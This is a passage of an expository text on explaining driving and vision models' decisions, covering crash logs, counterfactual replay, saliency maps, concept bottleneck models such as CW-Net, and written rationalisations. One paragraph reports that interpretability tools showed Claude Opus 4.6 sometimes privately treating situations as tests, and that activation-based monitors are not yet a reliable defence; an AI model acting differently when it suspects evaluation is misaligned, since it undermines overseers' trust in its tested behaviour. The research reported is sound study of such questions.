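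That list does not include labels or predicted paths. If Uber had recorded only the listed items in Tempe, investigators would have known that the system was engaged and that an alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Without the two right-hand columns of the table, they could not have discovered that the software kept discarding the woman's history. They had those columns because Uber was testing an experimental system, which recorded far more than an ordinary car does.

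Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who had run out between two stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo notified the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) uses video from the car and a school camera to show that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her. She reported minor injuries. The video does not show when the system first detected her or how it labelled her, both of which bear on whether it could have braked sooner.

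Some rules outside the federal system go further. California's vehicle code requires autonomous vehicles to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries outside the United States apply to cars that keep themselves in lane, requires a log of events such as the system switching on, asking the driver to take over, or starting an emergency manoeuvre. The log helps establish whether the driver or the system was in control. The Californian rule is more useful for explaining a perception failure, because engineers can replay the stored sensor data through the system.

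### Running the moment again

A network with unchanged weights gives essentially the same output for the same input. Engineers who have the original sensor data and the exact version of the software can therefore replay the data and check that the mistake recurs. They can then run counterfactual tests, much as Pomerleau did with his altered road images. For the Tempe crash, an engineer might delete the bicycle from the recorded data, or place the same woman on a crosswalk, and see whether the label becomes "pedestrian".

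Investigators can also test how a different system would have handled the same scene. The Volvo had factory-installed emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated its braking system's response to 20 versions of the woman's walk, with different speeds and angles. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

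Replaying a decision with parts of the image erased can also mislead. Suppose a network will choose "bicycle" if it detects either wheels or handlebars. If an engineer erases only the wheels, or only the handlebars, the label stays the same. She might conclude that neither matters, although the label depends entirely on at least one of them being present. Testing combinations would catch this, but 20 features that can each be present or absent give 2²⁰ combinations, slightly more than a million.

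Erasing things also creates images unlike any in the network's training data. If the engineer paints over the bicycle and leaves a grey smear, the label may change because of the smear. Researchers who remove objects from driving scenes to test a model's written reasons have the same problem. A recording also contains only what the sensors picked up on the path the car took. If the altered car brakes a second earlier, every later camera frame would look different, so the engineers need a simulator to continue.

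### Which pixels mattered?

Heat maps are meant to show which of the many possible changes to test first. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, introduced the simplest kind, which relies on a calculation that engineers already use in training.

The method starts by running the image through the network and picking one score, such as the 1.6 for "plastic bag". It then asks how much that score would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter. The answer is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel:

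importance of a pixel = |∂(score) ÷ ∂(brightness of the pixel)|

The vertical bars remove the sign, so a pixel that would lower the score is as important as one that would raise it. In a colour image each pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and the method keeps the largest. Finding the derivatives by replay would take a separate run for every pixel, or millions of runs for a large photograph. The network's equations instead allow a single calculation that works backwards from the score through the layers and gives all the derivatives at once. Training uses the same backward calculation to adjust weights.

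A derivative measures only the effect of tiny changes, which can mislead. Suppose the score for "plastic bag" rises as the texture of the pale shape gets more crumpled, then levels off. If the texture is already well past that point, changing it slightly has no effect, so the derivative is zero. The heat map would leave the texture dark, even though smoothing it out completely would change the label.

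Gradient maps also tend to look like scattered dots. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al., 2017) gives smoother results by using a late layer of the network, where the units respond to textures and parts of objects. That layer still keeps a rough grid of the image, for example 14 squares by 14. For each feature the layer detects, it holds a *feature map*, a set of activations showing how strongly the feature is present in each square.

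Grad-CAM first finds how sensitive the chosen score is to each feature map by averaging the derivatives over all the squares. This average is the map's weight. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results square by square. It sets negative totals to zero to show only evidence for the label. Finally, it enlarges the grid to the size of the image and displays it as a patch of colour.

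A simplified version of the pale shape example has a grid of four squares and two feature maps. One map responds to crumpled texture and has a weight of 0.2, and the other responds to empty road and has a weight of 0.6.

| Part of the image | Texture activation | Road activation | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left, with the pale shape | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |
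| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |

In the heat map, the road lights up and the shape stays dim, which suggests that the network is labelling the background. Researchers have used Grad-CAM to find real errors of this kind. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, where most of the doctors were men and most of the nurses were women. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After the researchers balanced the training pictures by gender, accuracy on new pictures rose from 82% to 90%, and the maps shifted towards features such as stethoscopes and white coats. As with ALVINN, the success of the fix supports the explanation of the error.

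### The tests that heat maps failed

A convincing heat map may still not reflect how the network made its decision. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the weights of a photo-labeling network with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. The network could no longer label photographs, so a map that depended on what it had learned should have changed a great deal.

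Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. But maps from *guided backpropagation*, a popular method that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, looked much the same even after many of the upper layers had been randomised. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise them. Some methods still produced maps that neatly traced the object. The researchers also pointed out that an ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained network, produces pictures very like some of these maps. Someone who sees a bird outlined in bright lines will naturally think the network relied on the bird.

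*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proves a result about a whole family of methods. The best-known are integrated gradients, which adds up the derivatives as an image changes gradually from a blank starting point to the real one, and SHAP, which averages the effect of adding each feature to many combinations of the others. Both are *complete*, meaning that the contributions they assign add up exactly to the difference between the model's scores for the real image and the starting point. Both are also *linear*, meaning that the explanation for the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations.

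Completeness can be a problem because it can force a method to give identical explanations for networks that behave differently. In a simple example, two networks' scores depend only on the brightness of one patch, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The first network's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the patch brightens. The second's rises from 0 to 2 when the patch is grey, then falls to 1 when it is white. For a white patch, a complete method must assign brightness a contribution of 1 in both networks, because both scores are 1 higher than they are for a black patch. But darkening the white patch slightly lowers the first score and raises the second.

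Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models as flexible as neural networks, any complete and linear method may do no better than random guessing at questions like this one. The same applies to finding out whether a model depends on a misleading feature, as Pomerleau needed to do with the grass. The theorems show that such methods can fail, but not that they fail on every network or image. They do not cover plain gradients or Grad-CAM, which are not complete. For someone with a specific question, the paper recommends a form of replay in which the model is run repeatedly on changed inputs.

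Later work found flaws in the 2018 test but did not show that heat maps are reliable. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that some of the results came from the choice of images and tasks. If the object is the only thing in the picture that stands out, a good map and a bad one will both highlight it. Binder and colleagues found a different flaw in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023). Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and whatever was strongly active there will probably still strongly influence the output, so some similarity between the maps is to be expected. They also showed that maps containing almost no information can pass the test easily, since random noise changes every time.

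In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained networks that they knew relied on a planted cue, then tested whether explanations would reveal the cue to someone who was not looking for it. The methods they tested did badly, especially when the cue was hard to see, like a blurred background. Some heat maps also suggested that a network depended on the cue when it did not. A crash investigator who already suspects the grass can use a heat map to decide what to test next, but a map that looks normal is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

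Another approach is to examine the network's units instead of the pixels, as Pomerleau did with his four. For years researchers thought this was hopeless in large networks because many units seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata now argues, as a working hypothesis, that much of the confusion came from the design of early networks. In the last layer of one well-known vision network, almost no units made sense to a person. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them did. If the hypothesis is right, an investigator could see from a log of activations that a unit for wheels was active in Tempe, but she would still need a counterfactual test to show that it produced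 the label.

### Failing to see or failing to know

Activations can also help sort mistakes into types before anyone explains a particular one. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. If a VLM says that a palace in Shenyang is in Beijing, it may have mistaken the building for the Forbidden City, or recognised the palace but got the city wrong. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested whether these two kinds of mistake leave different traces in the model's activations in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*.

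The researchers used four vision-language models (VLMs) with published weights and about 7,000 questions about pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They had first discarded any question that one of the models could answer from a blank white image. To check whether a model recognised the subject, they asked whether the picture showed, for example, a particular palace, then repeated the question with three wrong names. The model passed only if it said yes to the right name and no to all the others. To produce failures caused by the image, they took pictures that a model had recognised and gradually blurred, compressed and shrank them until it failed.

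If a model recognised the subject but answered wrongly, the researchers asked again with the name in the question. If the model could then say where "Mukden Palace" was, it had known the fact but failed to recall it from the picture. If it was still wrong, they counted the fact as unknown. This was the most common outcome for plants and animals, at 51% to 64% of cases, depending on the model.

Finally, Vo and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict these outcomes from the VLM's activations before it began its answer. The table gives the best average scores out of 100. The score for guessing varies because some outcomes are more common than others.

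| What the classifier had to tell apart | Score from activations | Score for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Subject recognised or not | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Image too degraded, or subject unfamiliar | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answer about a recognised subject | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Fact unknown, or known but not recalled | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The score in the second row is high, but a classifier could do well on this task just by detecting blur. The researchers had damaged all the degraded images themselves, while the unfamiliar subjects appeared in clean photographs. Vo and colleagues describe this part as a controlled stress test and warn that its results may not carry over to natural problems, such as an object half hidden behind another. The score in the last row is barely better than guessing. The activations therefore help predict whether the model will get the answer right, but are much less useful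 for identifying why a fact was missing.

They also used the predictions to decide whether GPT-5 should repair the image, name the subject, rewrite the question or supply a fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. In most cases the largest share of the gain came from supplying facts, which would help a model whether or not the diagnosis was right. The method is still attractive to an investigator because each label comes from testing what the model does rather than from the model's own explanation. Investigators could have used a similar test on the Tempe software to check whether the lidar data contained too little detail to identify a person, or whether the system had enough detail and still chose "bicycle".

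Investigators could also use systems that translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model writes a description of an activation pattern and a second tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt pattern is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the pattern, but nothing directly rewards the text for being true. Researchers at Anthropic used the system to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers confirmed this by other methods. A related tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies the concepts a model represents partway through its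 layers, and *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports a version that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic wants such tools because its investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The company already uses monitors built on this kind of tool, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

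## The view that the explanation must be part of the decision

Researchers apply heat maps and replays to networks that nobody designed for people to understand. Some researchers would instead redesign the network so that it first works out a short list of named concepts, such as "pedestrian" or "close to another vehicle", and then decides from that list alone. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the more general argument that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones.

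Proponents of this view argue that we can trust an explanation only if it is one of the steps that produce the decision. If a car produces its explanation alongside its steering, a false explanation does not make the driving worse, so an ordinary road test will not expose it. But if the car can brake for people only by using a unit for "pedestrian", it will hit pedestrians that the unit misses, and engineers will find the fault.

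### Deciding by way of named concepts

The standard design is the *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, sets out its two stages. A network first turns an image into one value for each concept, having learned from images that people labelled concept by concept. A second part then computes the score for each label from those values alone. In Park's models it is a simple sum:

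score of a label = constant + (weight 1 × concept 1) + (weight 2 × concept 2) + …

In a *hard* model, each concept value is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A *soft* model uses a probability instead, such as 0.85.

If the units in a layer like this had names, an investigator could see from the sum how much the crumpled texture and the empty road each contributed to the "plastic bag" score. Park does this with photographs of birds. When his model identified a rose-breasted grosbeak, the strongest evidence was that neither the belly nor the breast had a solid pattern.

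Counterfactual tests also become easier, because an engineer can change one concept value and recompute the label without editing the image. Researchers call this an *intervention* and often use it to correct mistakes. In Park's tests with 200 bird species and 112 concepts, an ordinary hard model identified the right species 67% of the time. Correcting its five least certain concept predictions raised this to 77%. Park's version also revises related concepts after each correction, since a bird with a black crown, for example, usually has a black throat too. Its accuracy rose from 72% to 97%.

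Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to driving in *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock*, using a concept layer that helps predict a vehicle's control commands. A team from MIT and the self-driving company Motional has since put a concept layer in a real car.

### A concept layer inside a planner

The team's system, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), first appeared in a 2024 preprint. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, gives the full account. CW-Net modifies the car's *planner*, the software that chooses a path. A separate perception system turns the sensor readings into a description of the objects around the car, and the planner receives this description rather than camera pixels.

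The original planner compared 146 candidate paths at a time. A fixed procedure generated 143 of them, and a network called the *scene encoder* generated the other three. The scene encoder also condensed the description of the surroundings into a set of numbers, h, which another network combined with each path. A final *reward layer* had learned from 80 hours of expert driving to score each combination by how closely the path resembled human driving. The car followed the path with the highest score.

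Kenny and colleagues replaced the reward layer with two new parts. They *froze* everything else, meaning training could not change its weights.

| Part | What it does | In CW-Net's training |
|---|---|---|
| Path generator, G | Proposes candidate paths | Frozen |
| Scene encoder, H | Condenses the surroundings into h | Frozen |
| Scene-and-path encoder, E | Combines h with one path | Frozen |
| Original reward layer, R | Scores each path | Replaced |
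| Concept classifier, C | Gives each path a set of concept scores | Trained |
| New reward layer, R′ | Scores each path from its concept scores alone | Trained |

The new planner selects a path, τ, by this formula:

chosen path = the τ with the highest R′(C(E(h, τ)))

E combines the scene with a path, C turns the result into concept scores, and R′ turns those scores into a reward. The original planner used R(E(h, τ)), without concept scores. A dashboard shows the driver the concept scores for the chosen path as percentages.

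Training gave equal weight to matching the concept labels and to choosing the path the original planner would have chosen. One version learned eight concepts, including "Approaching stopped vehicle" and "Close to another vehicle", from 500,000 labelled scenes. A second learned ten, including "Close to cyclist", from 3 million scenes.

In simulated driving on a public benchmark, CW-Net came within 1% of the original planner on every measure, so the extra layer barely affected performance. However, the original was an experimental planner with clear weaknesses. It avoided collisions in only 81% of cases when starting from a standstill.

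The concept scores were much less accurate. On scenes held back from training, average accuracy was 54%. Average recall was 77%, so the classifier caught about three-quarters of the cases where a concept applied. But average precision was 23%, so fewer than a quarter of its positive calls were right. Performance also varied greatly between concepts. On a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1, the classifier scored 0.82 for driving slowly and almost zero for being close to a cyclist.

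Kenny and colleagues argue that a concept the classifier recognises badly can be especially informative. If the classifier cannot tell a red light from a green one, the frozen planner may never have learned the difference, which could explain why it drives through red lights. This is useful to an engineer looking for faults, but it also means that a driver should not treat a high score as evidence of what is on the road.

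### Three surprises on a private track

The researchers tested CW-Net in a Motional car on a private track, with a safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher. They set only a rough plan for each day and did not stage the surprises.

The car kept stopping just before one passenger pick-up zone, and the driver assumed the zone was the reason. The display instead indicated "Close to another vehicle", the label for scenes with another vehicle less than three metres away. The driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on. The label's score fell and the car drove off, as the display had suggested it would.

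This success does not support the argument for putting the explanation inside the decision, because the car was running a different design. For the parked vehicles, Kenny and colleagues used another version they had built, which keeps the original reward layer and runs the concept classifier beside it. The original layer chose the path, and the concept scores had no effect on it. An explanation produced alongside the decision led the driver to the right answer, and moving the car confirmed it.

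Elsewhere on the track, the car reliably braked beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the score for "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team took the cone away, the car stopped in the same place, with a similar rise in the score and drop in speed. The researchers concluded that the planner had matched the scene to training scenes that contained a stopped vehicle. The test showed that the cone was not the cause, but it is weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation, because something else at that spot could also have made the car stop.

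In the last case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the score for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate backup system had braked each time.

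MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* credits CW-Net's explanations with revealing that the planner was wrongly configured. In the Nature account, the display showed only the low score, and later analysis found the cause. The low score alone could equally have meant that the classifier was bad at recognising cyclists, and its results on the held-back scenes suggest that it was. The score was still a valuable warning, because a driver who watched only the car's behaviour would have seen no mistakes.

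The cyclist case also shows a gap in the argument for concept layers. A faulty concept was supposed to be detectable because it would cause bad driving, but here the backup system hid the bad driving.

### Did the display help people predict the car?

Kenny and colleagues first showed replays of the three track cases to nine Motional drivers and engineers and to 30 members of the public. Participants chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something changed, and said how confident they were. They then watched the same video with the concept scores and answered the same questions again. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved, either by switching to the correct reason or by becoming suitably more or less confident. People whose understanding improved also tended to make better predictions. But there was no comparison group, so some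 of the improvement may have come from a second viewing.

A larger study had a comparison group and used videos from public roads in Las Vegas, where the safety driver drove the car by hand while CW-Net ran in the background. Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), mentions tests on public roads around Las Vegas but not that a person was driving. All the self-driving in the Nature study took place on the private track.

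The researchers picked moments when the human's driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour, such as braking for no visible reason. Each participant watched six surprising clips and six ordinary ones. After each clip the screen went black, and they answered questions about what the car was detecting, why it acted as it did, and what it would do if something changed. Of the 99 people in the final analysis, 51 had seen concept scores and 48 had seen the car's speed and steering.

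The table gives the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread between people. A positive number favours the concept scores. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Question | Surprising clips | Ordinary clips |
|---|---|---|
| What is the car taking in? | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why did it do that? | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What would it do if…? | 0.61 | −0.14 |

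For surprising events, the concept scores helped on all three questions. For ordinary events, Kenny and colleagues report no significant effect after correcting for the number of comparisons, and conclude that the display did no harm. But the −0.51 deserves more attention, because it is nearly as large as the benefit for prediction and would have counted as significant if it had been the only comparison. Seeing a list of concepts may lead people to find special reasons for ordinary driving.

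A human did the braking in the videos, so the study also cannot show that the display gave the true cause of what happened. It does show that people can learn from concept scores how the planner tends to behave. It is uncertain whether a driver could use the scores in time. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, tested in few scenarios with one type of planner, and say that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages.

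### What "causally faithful" covers

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations *causally faithful* because the concept scores are the only input to the layer that ranks the paths. This is true of the main design, so two candidate paths with identical concept scores get the same reward, whatever else differs between them. When a language model guesses from the video why a planner chose a path, nothing guarantees that its explanation matches what determined the choice.

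Tomov goes further: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." The cyclist test contradicts this, since the backup system braked the car without a concept triggering it. CW-Net explains only the planner's choice of path. It doesn't cover objects that the perception system missed, or anything that overrides the planner afterwards. The concept scores also don't affect which 146 paths the planner chooses from. The new reward layer is a small neural network rather than a simple sum like Park's, so the display shows how high each score is but not how much it affected the choice.

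CW-Net also does not show why a concept scores high. Its output can show that the score for "Approaching stopped vehicle" was high beside the cone, but the score comes from a frozen network that is as opaque as before. The planner may have reacted to a shadow, a kerb or an error in the description it received. The Uber software in Tempe had the same limitation, since people could read its labels but could not tell why it had assigned them.

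The most serious difficulty is that a unit's name may not describe all the information the unit carries. Suppose a soft concept model gives "lane marking" a value of 0.91 when there is grass beside the road and 0.95 when there is concrete. Both values mean a marking is almost certainly present. But the next layer receives the exact number and could learn to steer by the difference, which would repeat ALVINN's mistake and hide it under the label "lane marking".

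Researchers call this *leakage*, and two groups described it in 2021, a year after Koh and colleagues introduced the design. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace it to training, which rewards a unit for carrying enough information to predict its concept but does not penalise it for carrying more. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole image and still meet the training objective. They propose penalising a unit when its value differs from what its concept alone would predict.

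In one model Park tested, the final layer seems to rely on something other than the concepts as named. This *label-free* model learned its concepts from another network's scores for how well images match words, instead of from human labels. It classified 86.7% of a set of small photographs correctly into ten categories. Park then replaced its concept values with the reference answers, which should have helped. After 50 of the 143 concepts had been replaced, accuracy had fallen to 77.8%, while a hard model given the same help rose from 86.8% to 89.3%. Leakage may not account for the whole fall. The label-free model uses continuous values, so someone has to choose which number means "present", and a poor choice could also lower accuracy.

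A concept model can score well on a direct measure of leakage even when its explanations play no part in its decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four concept-model designs by how much more a predicted concept reveals about the final label than the concept's true value does. One design scored almost zero because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts.

Hard concepts prevent information from passing through the decimal places. In Park's comparison, this lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points on the three sets of photographs. Accuracy may fall further when the list of concepts is incomplete, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that it nearly always is. If nobody thought to include "scales", for example, a model that has to recognise reptiles must either make more mistakes or get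 the missing information through some other unit. Espinosa Zarlenga considers the second option acceptable, and often necessary, as long as the model still responds correctly when someone sets its concepts by hand.

CW-Net appears to depend on information beyond its labels. The eight-concept version has no concept for pedestrians or traffic lights. More importantly, the labels describe whole scenes, not individual paths. A classifier that reproduced them perfectly would give all 146 paths in a scene the same scores, leaving the reward layer no basis for choosing between them. The reward layer must therefore distinguish good paths from bad ones using differences in scores that the labels do not account for.

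Those differences may be harmless. A path that passes nearer to a parked van might get a higher score for "Close to another vehicle", which is a natural extension of the label's meaning. But the differences might just as well encode the shape of the path in a way unrelated to the label on the dashboard. The high score for driving performance fits either possibility, because the reward layer was trained to copy the original planner's choices in any way the scores allowed. An engineer could test this by replaying the drive past the cone with "Approaching stopped vehicle" held low for every path and the other scores unchanged. If the label is accurate, the planner should choose a path that keeps going.

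## The view that machines should explain themselves in words

CW-Net's dashboard can show only the concepts its designers listed. Supporters of the fourth view want cars to explain themselves in sentences, such as "the car is moving into the left lane because the school bus ahead is stopping." Sentences aren't restricted to a preset list of concepts, and they can connect what the car is doing to what another object is doing. Nvidia now publishes driving models that produce such sentences.

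### The case for words

A heat map of where a self-driving car's network looks would highlight a school bus whether the car was stopping behind it or pulling out to pass. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues pointed out in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) that such a map does not link a particular action to a particular thing in view. They added that a passenger would probably find it easier to ask for a spoken reason than to replay a map.

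Explanations in words are also useful to people who know nothing about neural networks. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) contrasted two explanations of why a system had called a bird a western grebe. One was the high activation of "filter 2", which only an engineer could use. The other was the bird's red eyes, which any bird watcher can check and dispute.

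A listener can also ask follow-up questions. After hearing about the bus, a passenger might ask whether the car had noticed the cyclist beside it, and an investigator might ask what the car would have done if the bus had kept moving. Nvidia offers something similar with Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model that answers questions in ordinary language about a scene filmed by several cameras. But a model may answer such questions from what it observes in the scene, as a passenger with a good view could. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), for example, asks an earlier model, Alpamayo 1.5, which objects are influencing driving decisions, and instructs it to rely strictly on the camera images and the vehicle's motion.

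The Next Web makes the commercial argument in *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* that carmakers will find it easier to get a car certified, have it audited and defend its actions if it can give reasons for its manoeuvres. That holds only if the reasons are true, which depends on how engineers train a system to produce them.

### Sentences that people would accept

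Hendricks and colleagues built what they believed was the first deep network to justify its labels in sentences. They started with a classifier that chose among 200 bird species and labeled 84% of photographs correctly. A second network received the predicted species and features of the photograph, and generated a sentence to follow "because". It was trained on 11,788 photographs, each with five sentences that people had written to describe the bird, not to explain a label.

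Training penalised the writing network when it failed to predict the words of a human description, and rewarded it when its sentence gave away the species. To measure this, a third network read the sentence without the photograph and guessed the bird:

training loss = error in predicting the human's words − λ × probability of the right species, given only the sentence

The constant λ sets how much the reward counts. Neither term refers to anything the classifier used. If the classifier recognised grebes by the water around them, training would still favour a sentence about red eyes, because people mention red eyes and few species have them. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged this by calling their sentences *justifications* and keeping the word *introspection* for accounts of how a model reaches its output.

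Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the system on 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank. The full system had the best average, 2.78. A version that received only the species name and not the photograph came close behind at 2.92, even though it wrote the same sentence for every photograph of a given species.

The researchers also gave the system wrong labels. When told that a photograph of a cliff swallow showed a painted bunting, it described "a small bird with a red belly and a blue head", colours that were not in the picture. A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), added a critic that checks whether each feature in the sentence appears in the image. The critic can catch an invented red belly, but it doesn't check whether the classifier used the features that are there.

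Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016), in *Attentive Explanations*, collected written explanations from people. For photographs of 397 activities, annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because…", which produced 54,000 explanations. Another 30,000 explained answers to questions about images. In both cases the annotators saw the correct answer and explained why it was correct, but a network might choose the same answer for different reasons.

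Their system used *attention*, weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to a result. It computed one attention map to answer the question and, after it had the answer, another to write the explanation. In one example it correctly answered that a person was skiing. The map for the answer concentrated on the skis and legs, while the map for the explanation covered different evidence. Park and colleagues acknowledged that the text "may not directly reflect the model's decision process", but thought that comparing the maps could reveal something about it. Quartz's *We don't understand how AI make most decisions* was less careful, saying that the system "documents the process along the way" instead of going back afterwards. It looked forward to a time when people could simply ask machines to explain their actions.

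### Whose reasons does a driving explainer learn?

Kim and colleagues applied the distinction to driving. They built and compared what they call *introspective explanations*, which draw on the internal state of the controller (the network that drives the car), and *rationalisations*, which justify the car's behaviour after the fact.

The researchers first trained a controller to copy human drivers. It took in the four latest camera frames and measurements such as the car's speed. It spread its attention over a grid of 240 image regions and produced an acceleration and a change of course. The researchers then froze the controller and trained a second network to describe and explain what it did. All versions of this explainer received the controller's two commands but differed in which image regions they attended to.

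| Version | Where the explainer looks | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly aligned | Wherever the controller looks | 62.4% |
| Weakly aligned | Its own choice, with a penalty for differing from the controller | 66.0% |
| Rationalisation | Its own choice, with no penalty | 64.0% |

The penalty compares the two sets of attention weights, region by region:

penalty = λ × sum over regions of [c × ln(c ÷ e)]

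Here c is the controller's weight for a region and e is the explainer's. Suppose there are only two regions, a car ahead and a road sign, and the controller gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the explainer gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the sum is 0.83. If it gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the sum falls to 0.03, so training pushes the explainer to give the car more weight. In one clip, the aligned versions mentioned a slow car in front, which the controller was attending to. The rationalising version left it out and wrote that the vehicle was turning right.

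The human ratings do not show a clear advantage for alignment. Three judges rated each explanation for 250 clips, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two approved it. The gap between 66% and 64% is five clips, which could easily be chance, and the version tied most tightly to the controller scored lowest. The percentages also measure only how plausible the explanations were, because the judges could rate how well a sentence fitted the scene but had no way of knowing what had influenced the controller.

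The explainer's training sentences had the same limitation. Kim and colleagues hired online workers to watch 6,984 dashcam videos, more than 77 hours of driving, and imagine they were driving instructors. The workers wrote down what each driver was doing and why. They had not been in the cars, so they were guessing at the drivers' reasons, and the explainer learned to present such guesses as a neural network's reasons. Kim and colleagues called the annotations rationalisations and said it was "currently impossible" to collect the controller's real reasons.

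The arithmetic of training shows why such data rewards plausibility. For each sentence, the explainer's error is:

error = −[ln p(first word) + ln p(second word) + …]

Each p is the probability that the explainer gave to the word the annotator wrote. Suppose the controller slows for a shadow near a junction where the light happens to be red, and the annotator writes "because the light is red". An explainer that gives "light" a probability of 0.6 adds 0.5 to its error. One that gives "shadow" a higher probability and "light" only 0.1 adds 2.3. Because training reduces this error, it moves the explainer towards the false reason.

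The attention penalty works against this, but it affects only where the explainer looks. Even if the explainer's attention matched the controller's perfectly, it could still give the wrong reason for looking there. For example, a network that steers by the grass could produce a sentence about the barrier beside it. A controller may also attend to regions that have no effect on its driving. Kim and colleagues noted that an earlier method for filtering out such regions had removed about 60% of the highlighted pixels.

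### Driving models that write first

In that system the controller acts first and never reads the explanation. Nvidia's Alpamayo models, which are vision-language-action models (VLAs), instead take in camera images and write a short piece of reasoning before they output a path for the car. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes this design, and *VLADriveBench* (2026) confirms that the later Alpamayo 1.5 shares it.

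The model receives recent frames from the car's cameras, a record of the car's own movement and sometimes a route instruction. It cuts each image into patches and converts them into *tokens*, the same kind of unit that a language model uses for pieces of words. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. A vision-language model then writes the reasoning one token at a time, each based on the images, the movement and the text so far. At an all-way stop, Alpamayo-R1 wrote that the car was stopping because of the stop sign and oncoming traffic, and that it had to yield to a black SUV and a white pickup.

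While it reads and writes, the vision-language model stores activations for every token. A second network, the *action expert*, reads this store and produces the path. It starts from random numbers and improves them in ten steps:

new plan = old plan + 0.1 × correction

The action expert computes each correction from the old plan and the stored activations. The plan consists of 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, the quantity PilotNet produced. Standard equations of motion turn the pairs into positions on the road.

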